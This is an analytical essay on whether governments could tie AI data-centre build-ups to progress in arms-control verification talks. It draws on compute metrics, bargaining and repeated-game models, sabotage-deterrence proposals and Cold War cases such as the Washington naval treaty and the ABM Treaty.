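# Linking AI compute expansion to progress in arms-control verification talks

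## What it means to tie computing capacity to arms-control talks

A government that ties its AI computing capacity to arms-control talks makes the size or pace of its build-up depend on what a rival does in those talks. For example, a state planning ten large AI data centres over five years might announce that it will build two a year for as long as its rival keeps foreign inspectors out of comparable sites, but will stop at four if the rival lets them in. No government appears to have adopted such a policy, though there are build-ups large enough to be made conditional in this way. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) has requested $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 for an "AI Arsenal initiative", which would pay for highly secure data centres and AI supercomputers.

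The imagined announcement can mean different things, depending on what the state would have built anyway. If it wanted only four data centres, the other six are a threat to expand unless the talks progress. NATO made this kind of threat in 1979, when it prepared to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering Moscow negotiations. If the state wanted all ten, stopping at four is conditional restraint, because the state is holding back planned growth while the talks progress. The rival cannot see the original plan, and the state has a motive to overstate it or to present a pause caused by an electricity shortage as a concession.

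In a trade, a state scraps existing chips, hands them over or puts them under foreign monitoring, and gets something in return. The chips may be worth less than they look, because AI hardware ages fast. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A state that surrenders four-year-old chips loses capacity for running models, but little of its ability to train the best ones.

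The forms can also combine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which a US company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, at a time when the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. The United States agrees to slow down, and China monitors the slowdown and perhaps also receives the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. China's threat is to go to war rather than to build more data centres, but one side's AI development still becomes something to bargain over.

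### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. It is supplied by AI chips (also called AI accelerators), processors specialised for doing enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The most relevant here are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. A server combines several such chips with ordinary processors, storage and network links. Servers stand in racks, and a data centre is a set of buildings full of racks, with the power supply and cooling they need. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical non-AI rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The whole facility draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

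Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count of them is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert the count into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

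Electricity gives a rougher measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 11 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each of the ten imagined data centres held 100,000 H100-equivalents, the full programme would need about a gigawatt. But the ratio depends on whose chips are used. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 21 megawatts per 10,000, excluding cooling. A treaty limit in megawatts would therefore leave China with about half as much compute as the United States. A limit in H100-equivalents would avoid that problem, but the parties would need to know which chips each data centre contains.

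The H100-equivalent measures how much arithmetic chips can do, but leaves out their memory and how fast they exchange data. Both matter for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold. Two states with equal totals of H100-equivalents could therefore have different capacities for running agents.

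### Training and inference

Training is using computation to create or improve a model. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or analyse an image. The same chips can usually do both.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The difference matters for arms control because a larger stock of chips finishes the same run sooner. Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP on some 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will have a capacity of 2×10²¹ FLOP/s. At that theoretical peak, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Real runs reach only part of the peak, so a week or two is more realistic, but an inspector who visits once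 a month could still miss a run that short.

Many proposals for AI agreements rely on a compute threshold above which a training run is forbidden or a state must declare it. Unless the threshold is revised, it permits more capable models over time. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a training run just under the threshold two years from now would produce a model that would take eight times as much compute to train today.

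Thresholds on training also miss a growing share of compute use. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2023 that training was the best point of control because inference needed so much less compute. A single answer still takes far less compute than training, but total inference no longer does. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. Even within research and development, most of the compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A state could therefore obey a limit on large training runs and still use most of its chips freely. A limit on the chips themselves would cover all these uses, which is one reason to link talks to capacity and not only to training.

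### Why governments treat compute as a military capability

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says advanced compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities" (quoted in Gizmodo). War on the Rocks (2026) lists what those capabilities might be: better intelligence collection and analysis, target recommendations, support for commanders' decisions, and vehicles and weapons that manoeuvre by themselves. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon wants commercial models for battle management, threat detection and supply logistics. The Pentagon's strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) lists infrastructure first among the things the armed forces need to adopt AI faster.

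Cyber operations are the most concrete case. In spring 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing because it could break into government databases and the systems of banks and hospitals. Government and industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), although the company had trained it as a general-purpose model. A state needs compute both to create such a model and to run many copies of it at once.

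Weapons research is harder to trace in public sources. MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative* reports that the Pentagon plans to spend more than $1.5 billion over two fiscal years on AI, high-performance computing and research under the Genesis Mission, a White House science programme. It is unclear how much of that will go into weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that Chinese copies of American models, stripped of their safeguards, could serve as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. In the same testimony, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he put the American lead at six to twelve months and said that keeping it depended on chips, power, innovation and capital.

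Most compute belongs to companies and does commercial work. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request is large for a government programme, but OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Ownership also doesn't show whether capacity is military or civilian. The US Army has conditionally chosen private investors to build commercial data centres on two of its bases in exchange for computing power (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In November it sought developers for nine bases (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). A cautious rival that counts data centres to judge military strength would count all of such a building as military.

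### Arms control, verification and confidence-building

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. This includes treaties that keep a technology from spreading, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; outright bans, such as the one on anti-personnel mines; and numerical limits, such as those New START put on American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. A cap on chips or training runs would be closest to a numerical limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a full regime of this sort, with compute thresholds, AI hardware concentrated in known places, restrictions on some research, and international verification.

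Lamberth and Scharre read the record as showing that states keep to such agreements mostly because of reciprocity, with each side complying because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Linking compute expansion to progress in talks applies the same principle before a treaty exists.

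Reciprocity works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, while the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the parties must confirm both that a state's declared uses of compute are what it says they are and that it has no large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train does not prove that it is safe or militarily harmless.

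*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes arms control from confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation and set no agreed limits or reductions. The standard example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let the two governments talk during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 but did not remove any missiles from either arsenal. Because such measures are voluntary, they are easy to drop. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks classes the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, because they do not restrain either side's AI or include any means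 of verification.

The distinction matters for how a government words its condition. If it promises to hold back while talks "make progress", a rival can offer a hotline and keep building while the government holds back. Making inspections the condition, as in the imagined case, prevents this but may be too demanding for a first step. *The Closing Window* recommends starting with an exchange of information on the locations of major data centres. This would not impose any limits, but it would give later inspectors a list to check.

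### Leverage and checking

Linking compute to talks therefore raises the questions of whether the condition gives the state leverage, meaning that the rival would rather accept limits than face the build-up, and whether anyone could check the resulting deal. The answers depend on each other. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting only themselves could put them at a disadvantage. A rival that expects a deal to be uncheckable has little reason to bargain for it, even if the build-up alarms it.

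*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. That condition gets harder to meet over time. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that advances in secret reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8. These figures are not forecasts, but the mechanism matters for what a state should offer to hold back. If countries pause training but keep accumulating chips, the agreement still becomes harder to sustain, though slower compute growth on both sides would slow that process.

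## When a conditional build-up gives a rival reason to stop

A state that ties its compute expansion to talks threatens to build if the talks fail and promises to stop if they succeed. The rival has to believe both. If it doubts the threat, it expects to lose nothing by turning down a deal, and if it doubts the promise, it has no reason to make concessions because it expects the data centres to go up anyway.

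Suppose the build-up is worth V to the state and costs c, and a deal is worth D, mainly because the rival holds back too. The state will build if talks fail only if V − c is more than 0, and it will stop if they succeed only if V − c is less than D. So its threat and its promise are both credible only when V − c lies between 0 and D.

Suppose that building costs 10 and a deal is worth 6. (The numbers in all of this section's worked examples are illustrative.) If the build-up is worth 14, the state gains 4 by building, so it would build without a deal but would rather have the deal. If the build-up is worth 20, the state gains 10 by building. Its threat to build is very credible, but its promise to stop is not, because it would be giving up 10 to get 6. If the build-up is worth 8, the state would lose 2 by building, so the rival can ignore the threat. The threat and the promise are both credible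 only when the build-up is worth between 10 and 16, so a more valuable build-up doesn't always give more leverage.

The rival also compares the harm it would suffer from the build-up with the harm from the limits on offer. If the build-up would do it 5 units of harm and the limits 8, it refuses the deal even if it believes everything the other side has said.

The state's preference can also change during the talks, because money already spent no longer counts in the comparison. For the build-up worth 14, once the state has spent 2 of the 10, finishing costs 8 more and brings a net gain of 6, the same as the deal. Beyond that point, the state prefers to finish unless the deal lets it sell or keep using what it has built, so its promise to stop is credible only for the first fifth of the budget. Commercial demand for compute makes this worse, since it raises V whether or not the talks succeed.

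A country's threat to build up may not be credible if it fears AI itself. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, a country that catches its rival cheating must decide whether to restart its own development. In the main example it does, because regaining its strategic position is worth the extra cost and risk. But Gan also runs the model with much higher risks, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a completed pause. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters its rival. The leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have reduced the danger of a race enough.

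*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, the expected harm from a disaster has no effect on a player's decision to deploy, because waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because the victim can strike back. The two papers disagree because Gan assumes that a second racer adds to the danger. A government that thinks its rival will run the risk anyway will build no matter how bad a disaster it expects, so its threat to build is credible. It may still value a deal highly, since only a deal would stop the rival as well.

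### Making the promise believable

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a founding text on bargaining between adversaries, points out that a threat is a burden to the state making it when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds, because that is when the state has to carry it out. For the state with ten planned data centres, success means giving up six of them. It may have to do this after the rival has already let the inspectors in, when the state has the least to gain from keeping its promise.

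Firm language does little to convince a rival. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling distinguishes deceiving the other side about facts, as when a buyer lies about his income, from purely tactical bluffing. A government can do both, by exaggerating its building plans and by insisting on terms it would drop under pressure. Schelling's remedy was for a bargainer to give up some of its choices, so that the other side no longer has to rely on its word. For example, a legislature could make funding for new sites lapse on the day inspectors certify that the rival has complied.

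A penalty for breaking the promise has the same effect. When V is 20, c is 10 and D is 6, the state gains 4 by reneging, so any penalty above 4 makes the promise credible. If V were 100, the penalty would have to exceed 84. V is similarly high for a leader that expects a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI, and it is hard to think of a penalty large enough to make its promise credible.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival even if it could. It identifies two difficulties that also apply to a promise not to build. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage and then break its word. Second, a rival may believe the present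 leaders but doubt their successors, or doubt what the same leaders will want once they are able to dominate.

Public commitments are a weak answer to either problem. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but they can do so only if they still have some power. A stronger option is a "foreclosure guarantee", Patell and Guest's term for an action that makes a promise difficult or impossible to break. For compute, this might mean handing chips over rather than switching them off.

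But the promise doesn't have to be perfect. A rival may be unsure whether AI can bring decisive power at all, whether the United States is about to gain that power, or whether the United States would misuse it. Patell and Guest argue that under this kind of uncertainty, a modest increase in confidence may be enough to prevent a war. It could also make a deal on compute worthwhile, though a rival giving up its own capacity would probably want more assurance than one deciding whether to attack.

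### Cheating and detection delay

A deal that both sides want when they sign it may still fail later, because each might do better by secretly building while the other holds back. Game theorists analyse this as a repeated game, in which two states face the same choice in every period and can respond to each other's past actions.

Let R be a state's payoff in each period when both states hold back, P its payoff when both race, and T its payoff while it cheats undetected, with T > R > P. The discount factor d is the weight a state gives the next period relative to the present one. If d = 0.9, a gain of 10 next period counts as 9 today. The detection delay L is the number of periods before the other state discovers the cheating and goes back to racing for good.

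A state that complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheater gets T for L periods and P ever after, worth [T(1 − dᴸ) + P·dᴸ]/(1 − d). Setting the value of compliance at or above the value of cheating and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At d = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so restraint holds if cheating is detected within six periods. If cheating brings a lead that lasts after the cheating is discovered, T might be 9. The right-hand side then rises to 0.75, and restraint holds only if detection takes no more than two periods.

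| Illustrative case | T | R | P | d | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| Cheater gains a lasting lead | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| Racing is worse for the cheater | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.9 | 10 periods |
| States care less about the future | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 periods |

The threat to build affects the rival's choice through P. If the rival would face more compute once the race resumed, it would get less from racing, so restraint could hold despite a longer delay. A credible build-up can therefore partly make up for slow inspections.

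In practice L has to include the time a state takes to respond as well as the time it takes to find out. A state that holds only land and power connections needs longer to catch up than one with finished but idle data centres. In Gan's example, cooperation can last 18.9 months if the response is immediate, 14.8 months if it is delayed by one month, and 10.9 months if it is delayed by two.

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. Gan assumes that detection is a matter of chance and finds that, at the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that worries about an irrational or desperate rival would therefore want much more monitoring.

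Gan also finds that rivals with similar capabilities need more monitoring. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind in capability, it needs only 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that freezes its compute while its rival's keeps growing therefore makes the eventual agreement harder to verify.

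All of this assumes that cheating benefits the cheater in the short run. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) instead treats the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. Verification then works by showing each side that the other is holding back, without changing what either would gain or lose by racing.

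Without that assurance, even slight suspicion can cause an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two states that almost certainly prefer peace, but each has a small chance of being a type that always wants more weapons. Under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain, because each state arms in case the other is that type or is arming out of the same fear. If the chance is small enough, talks can bring the probability of a race close to zero, even though they are not binding. In a trust dilemma, then, opening talks may do more good than threatening to build, since a threat could suggest that the state making it is the type that always wants more weapons.

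### Bargaining through actions

States can also bargain without a treaty. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), George Downs and David Rocke define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's policy through actions rather than diplomatic exchanges. It differs from coercion because the outcome depends on some voluntary cooperation from both sides. A state bargains this way when it pauses work on a data centre and waits to see whether its rival does the same.

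In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a systematic strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. *Escalation or Reconciliation*, in Peace Magazine, describes how the steps get larger if the rival reciprocates. One state begins by announcing a small conciliatory step and taking it without waiting for an agreement. Osgood wanted the risk of each later step to depend on how the rival had responded to the earlier ones. A state using GRIT carries out part of its promise first and risks only what it gives up in that step, whereas a conditional build-up starts with a threat and requires the rival to trust a promise.

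In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed a large but reversible step of this kind, which Downs and Rocke quote. The United States would build 400 small single-warhead missiles but temporarily take half of its nuclear forces out of action. It would send half of its submarines to the Antarctic, put half of its bombers into storage, and pile 20 metres of earth over half of its Minuteman missile silos. The Soviet Union would have six weeks to follow suit, and if it did, the arrangement would become permanent. The Soviet Union could have checked much of this from the outside, and the United States could have undone it if the Soviets had refused.

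The steps can include measures other than reductions. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) thought it was an open question whether rivals should negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones, because measures against surprise attack are meant to preserve a nuclear striking force. By the same reasoning, a state could offer to put new compute in a few large, easily inspected sites instead of building less of it.

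How well gestures work depends on the rival. In Downs and Rocke's simulation, two states have been racing for some time, each at the rate that suits it best, when one considers a cooperative gesture. The other might match it, keep building regardless, or answer with a smaller gesture. Downs and Rocke compared seven strategies for the first state, varying how likely it was to face each kind of opponent. Against a rival that keeps building regardless, restraint only gives the rival an advantage. Against a cautious rival, the gestures can keep shrinking. If each side answers with half of what it has just seen, a cut of 10 leads to cuts of 5, 2.5 and so on. The simulation also included some bias, and Downs and Rocke noted that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible.

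In the earlier *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson listed several reasons why states misread each other: deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Problems of control matter a great deal for compute because companies own most of it. A firm that finishes a data centre during an official pause can make its government look dishonest. States can use an explicit agreement to settle in advance whether such a site counts, which is a good reason not to rely on actions alone. Downs and Rocke (1990) likewise treat tacit bargaining as something states can combine with formal negotiation.

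### Bargaining chips and the demand for equality

A bargaining chip is a weapons programme that a state pursues or keeps partly to trade it away. In the 1970s, American negotiators used such programmes while insisting that any agreement leave the two sides with equal forces. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, argued that combining bargaining chips with a demand for equality is self-defeating, even though neither rules out arms control on its own.

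Suppose two states have 100 missiles each and one plans to build 20 more. It offers to cancel the plan if its rival scraps 20 existing missiles. Accepting would leave the rival with 80 missiles against 100, so a rival that also insists on equality refuses. It starts its own 20-missile programme and offers to cancel it if the first state does the same. Both sides still have 100 missiles if the talks succeed, and 120 if they fail. Hayes concluded that the strategy creates no pressure towards reductions and probably starts a new round of competition.

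The programmes are also hard to give up. To make a bargaining chip convincing, a government has to spend money on it and argue in public that the country needs it. Contractors, officers and officials then come to depend on the programme or believe in it. Hayes thought that the United States had lost its chance to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads in this way, because testing went ahead during the negotiations. This has the same effect as sunk costs in the worked example, except that politics also makes the programme seem more valuable.

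Hayes would have replaced bargaining chips with public, unilateral reductions and challenged the other side to match them, much as Osgood proposed. He was also willing to accept some inequality if it led to real cuts.

In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, Cooper (2025) argues that China and Russia have little reason to negotiate nuclear limits while they are expanding their arsenals and the United States is not. He proposes using a small American build-up as a bargaining chip. The United States would put 25 to 50 more warheads on existing missiles, among other steps, and offer equal limits for all three countries at or below current American levels. His stated aim is balance rather than superiority. He thinks this approach helped produce several Cold War treaties, though he admits that cause and effect are hard to establish.

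Cooper and Hayes start from different situations, and Cooper isn't answering Hayes directly. Hayes assumed rough equality, where any real concession would put the state making it behind. Cooper's build-up would narrow gaps he thinks have opened, so it could lead to an equal limit. A country that leads in compute and threatens to extend its lead fits neither case. Its rival may suspect that the talks are meant to lock in that lead. That suspicion would have some basis, since Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), counts military advantage among the three historical purposes of arms control, along with disarmament and stability.

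Hayes's objection is somewhat weaker when applied to compute. He complained that states were trading away future programmes and leaving existing forces alone. But if compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, today's chips will be less than 40% of the total a year from now, so an agreement that only cancelled planned growth would still matter a great deal. Cooper's proposal also partly addresses momentum, since some of his measures only prepare for a larger build-up. A state that secures sites and permits but delays buying the chips can still threaten to expand, while having spent less money on the build-up.

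### Stalling and building in response

A rival can believe both the threat and the promise and still choose to build more rather than make a deal. In Gan's game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible, because neither side gains by stopping alone if it expects the other to race. A threatened expansion can create that expectation, particularly if the rival has to order chips and power equipment years ahead, before it knows how the talks will end.

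Stalling is attractive to the rival when the state holds back on building during the talks. If the state would otherwise build two data centres a year, two years of inconclusive talks leave it with four fewer, while the rival loses almost nothing. A rival that expects its position to improve has even more reason to wait. Cooper describes China's position in nuclear talks as temporarily weak, which makes China likely to take a hard line now rather than accept limits before it has caught up.

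The conditions that make a deal easy to enforce can also make it slow to reach. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), points out that states which care a lot about the future have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for a better one, since they'll live with its terms for a long time. In the repeated game, a higher d lengthens the tolerable detection delay, but it may also lengthen the negotiations.

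Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that a government that seems eager for an agreement invites the other side to demand political concessions for it. For example, the more American officials stress the importance of a hotline with China, the more useful it becomes for Beijing to show resolve by not answering. If Washington announced that its data-centre programme depended on talks, Beijing could likewise ask for concessions on Taiwan or export controls just in return for attending. A deadline after which building resumes automatically would limit this leverage, as long as the state was prepared to build.

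Even a successful agreement may shift competition to whatever it doesn't limit. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) recounts Schelling's complaint in 1985 that the superpowers had argued over numbers of weapons while accuracy, speed of delivery and other destabilising features kept improving. It adds that successive American administrations kept modernising their forces partly to reassure allies and win over sceptics at home. A government might similarly need to promise more spending on algorithms or autonomous weapons to get a limit on compute through its legislature, which would give the rival good reason to value the limit less.

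### Threatening sabotage instead

Besides building more, a state can put pressure on a rival's AI programme by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The threat of these attacks is supposed to deter states from making such a bid.

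In the repeated game, a threat to build lowers P, the payoff from racing. A threat of sabotage mainly lowers T, because sabotage can take away the lasting lead that a cheater hopes to gain. If the threat lowered T from 9 to 5 in the example, the tolerable detection delay would rise from two periods to six. It also adds no compute to the race, since it needs no new data centres. But carrying it out means attacking another country, possibly a nuclear power, whereas a state that threatens to build may have wanted to build anyway.

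*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes researchers at RAND who doubt that sabotage would deter a determined rival. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have reason to avoid the riskiest methods, above all handing AI research over entirely to AI. This seems right, but it makes MAIM more a way of slowing a race than of preventing one. A conditional build-up gives the rival a clearer reason to comply, since a rival that complies can keep the capacity it already has.

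Critics have also asked what exactly would trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line for deterrence, and that AI development has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one red line and argue that some ambiguity can be useful. They give the example of the American power grid, which no one has taken down with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said precisely how it would respond. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike a blackout, automated research could go unnoticed outside the laboratory.

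The most serious objection is that rivals may be unable to tell how close a country is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing capacity and data centres are poor guides. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Progress might also come too suddenly for intelligence agencies to follow, or be spread across many laboratories. The spying needed to track it could also help a state steal the technology, which gives its rival a reason to hide even harmless work.

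These problems can lead to mistakes in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and fail to act until it was too late. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards better verification, because governments are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason.

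A link between compute and talks has the same poor visibility as MAIM, but a false alarm does less harm. A government that mistakes a cloud service for a military project builds a few data centres it didn't need, whereas under MAIM it might start a war. Missing a real breakthrough does about the same harm in both cases. A compute link is also simpler to verify, because the agreement can be about the data centres themselves rather than how close anyone is to superintelligence. But verifying data centres would not rule out a breakthrough made with little compute.

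Limited sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states learn to protect AI projects from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes will be left, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a more basic assumption, that rivals can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress before smarter-than-human systems exist. If that stage passes too quickly, there will not be enough time to bomb a rival's project or build new data centres.

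A state that threatens to expand its compute must consider that its rival may threaten sabotage. An expansion large enough to persuade the rival to negotiate could look like the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent. Patell and Guest warn that the danger of preventive attack depends on what adversaries believe about American AI, even if decisive dominance is technically impossible. The state therefore has a reason to announce the size of each step in advance and to build where others can see it, although visible data centres are also easier to attack.

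## What happened when states tied weapons programmes to talks

Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War, and analysts read it in opposite ways. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) examines four nuclear treaties that American officials and analysts often credit to spending on new weapons. Woolf found the link doubtful in most of them. Her review was published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such treaties. Cooper bases his case for a new American build-up partly on three of the same treaties. To judge between the two readings, it helps to ask what the government built, what it asked for in return for stopping, how the rival responded, and what else could explain the result.

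### The battleships of 1916

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which would have made the US Navy as strong as Britain's. The law allowed the president to suspend construction if states set up an international tribunal that made competitive armaments unnecessary. This provision had no effect, and Britain and Japan planned large new ships.

At the Washington conference in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (the largest warships), 15 of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan scrapped ships too. The treaty of February 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 between the American, British and Japanese battle fleets and stopped most new battleship building for ten years.

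The unfinished ships gave Hughes something to trade, and Japan would have struggled to match them. But Congress was reluctant to pay to finish them, and the other governments also wanted to save money after the First World War. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for six tons to America's ten. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that, besides scrapping ships, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. The build-up probably helped, but it was part of a wider bargain that all three governments had reasons to want.

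### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In the late 1960s President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both superpowers give up anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and freeze their offensive forces. The Soviet Union refused. According to Cooper, it was catching up in offensive missiles and seemed to be ahead in defences, so a freeze would have taken away both advantages.

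Johnson then went ahead with a limited American system. In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which was to have a dozen sites, mainly to protect missile and bomber bases. At first his administration didn't offer to stop building it in exchange for anything. But in August 1969 the Senate split evenly on whether to cut off the money, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break the tie. When senators tried again in 1970, the administration defended Safeguard as a bargaining chip, an argument aimed at Congress as much as at Moscow.

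In April 1970 American negotiators proposed limiting each side to one or two ABM bases, and the Soviets immediately accepted the principle. The offer was this low partly because Congress was reluctant to fund Safeguard, the American ABM system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites in the near future. They wanted a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number.

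That summer the Senate began to seem more generous, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. The American delegates later reduced this to two for one, while the Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and the argument lasted most of a year. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two bases, and they cut the limit to one each in 1974. In this case, a stronger bargaining chip led the state holding it to demand more, which delayed the agreement.

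The Soviets also had their own reasons to sign. *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the superpowers' arms talks, reports that a Soviet scientific committee had decided by October 1967 that a national missile defence was infeasible. After the first round of talks in November 1969, Moscow saw no prospect at the time of building a large system that worked and preferred a treaty limiting both sides.

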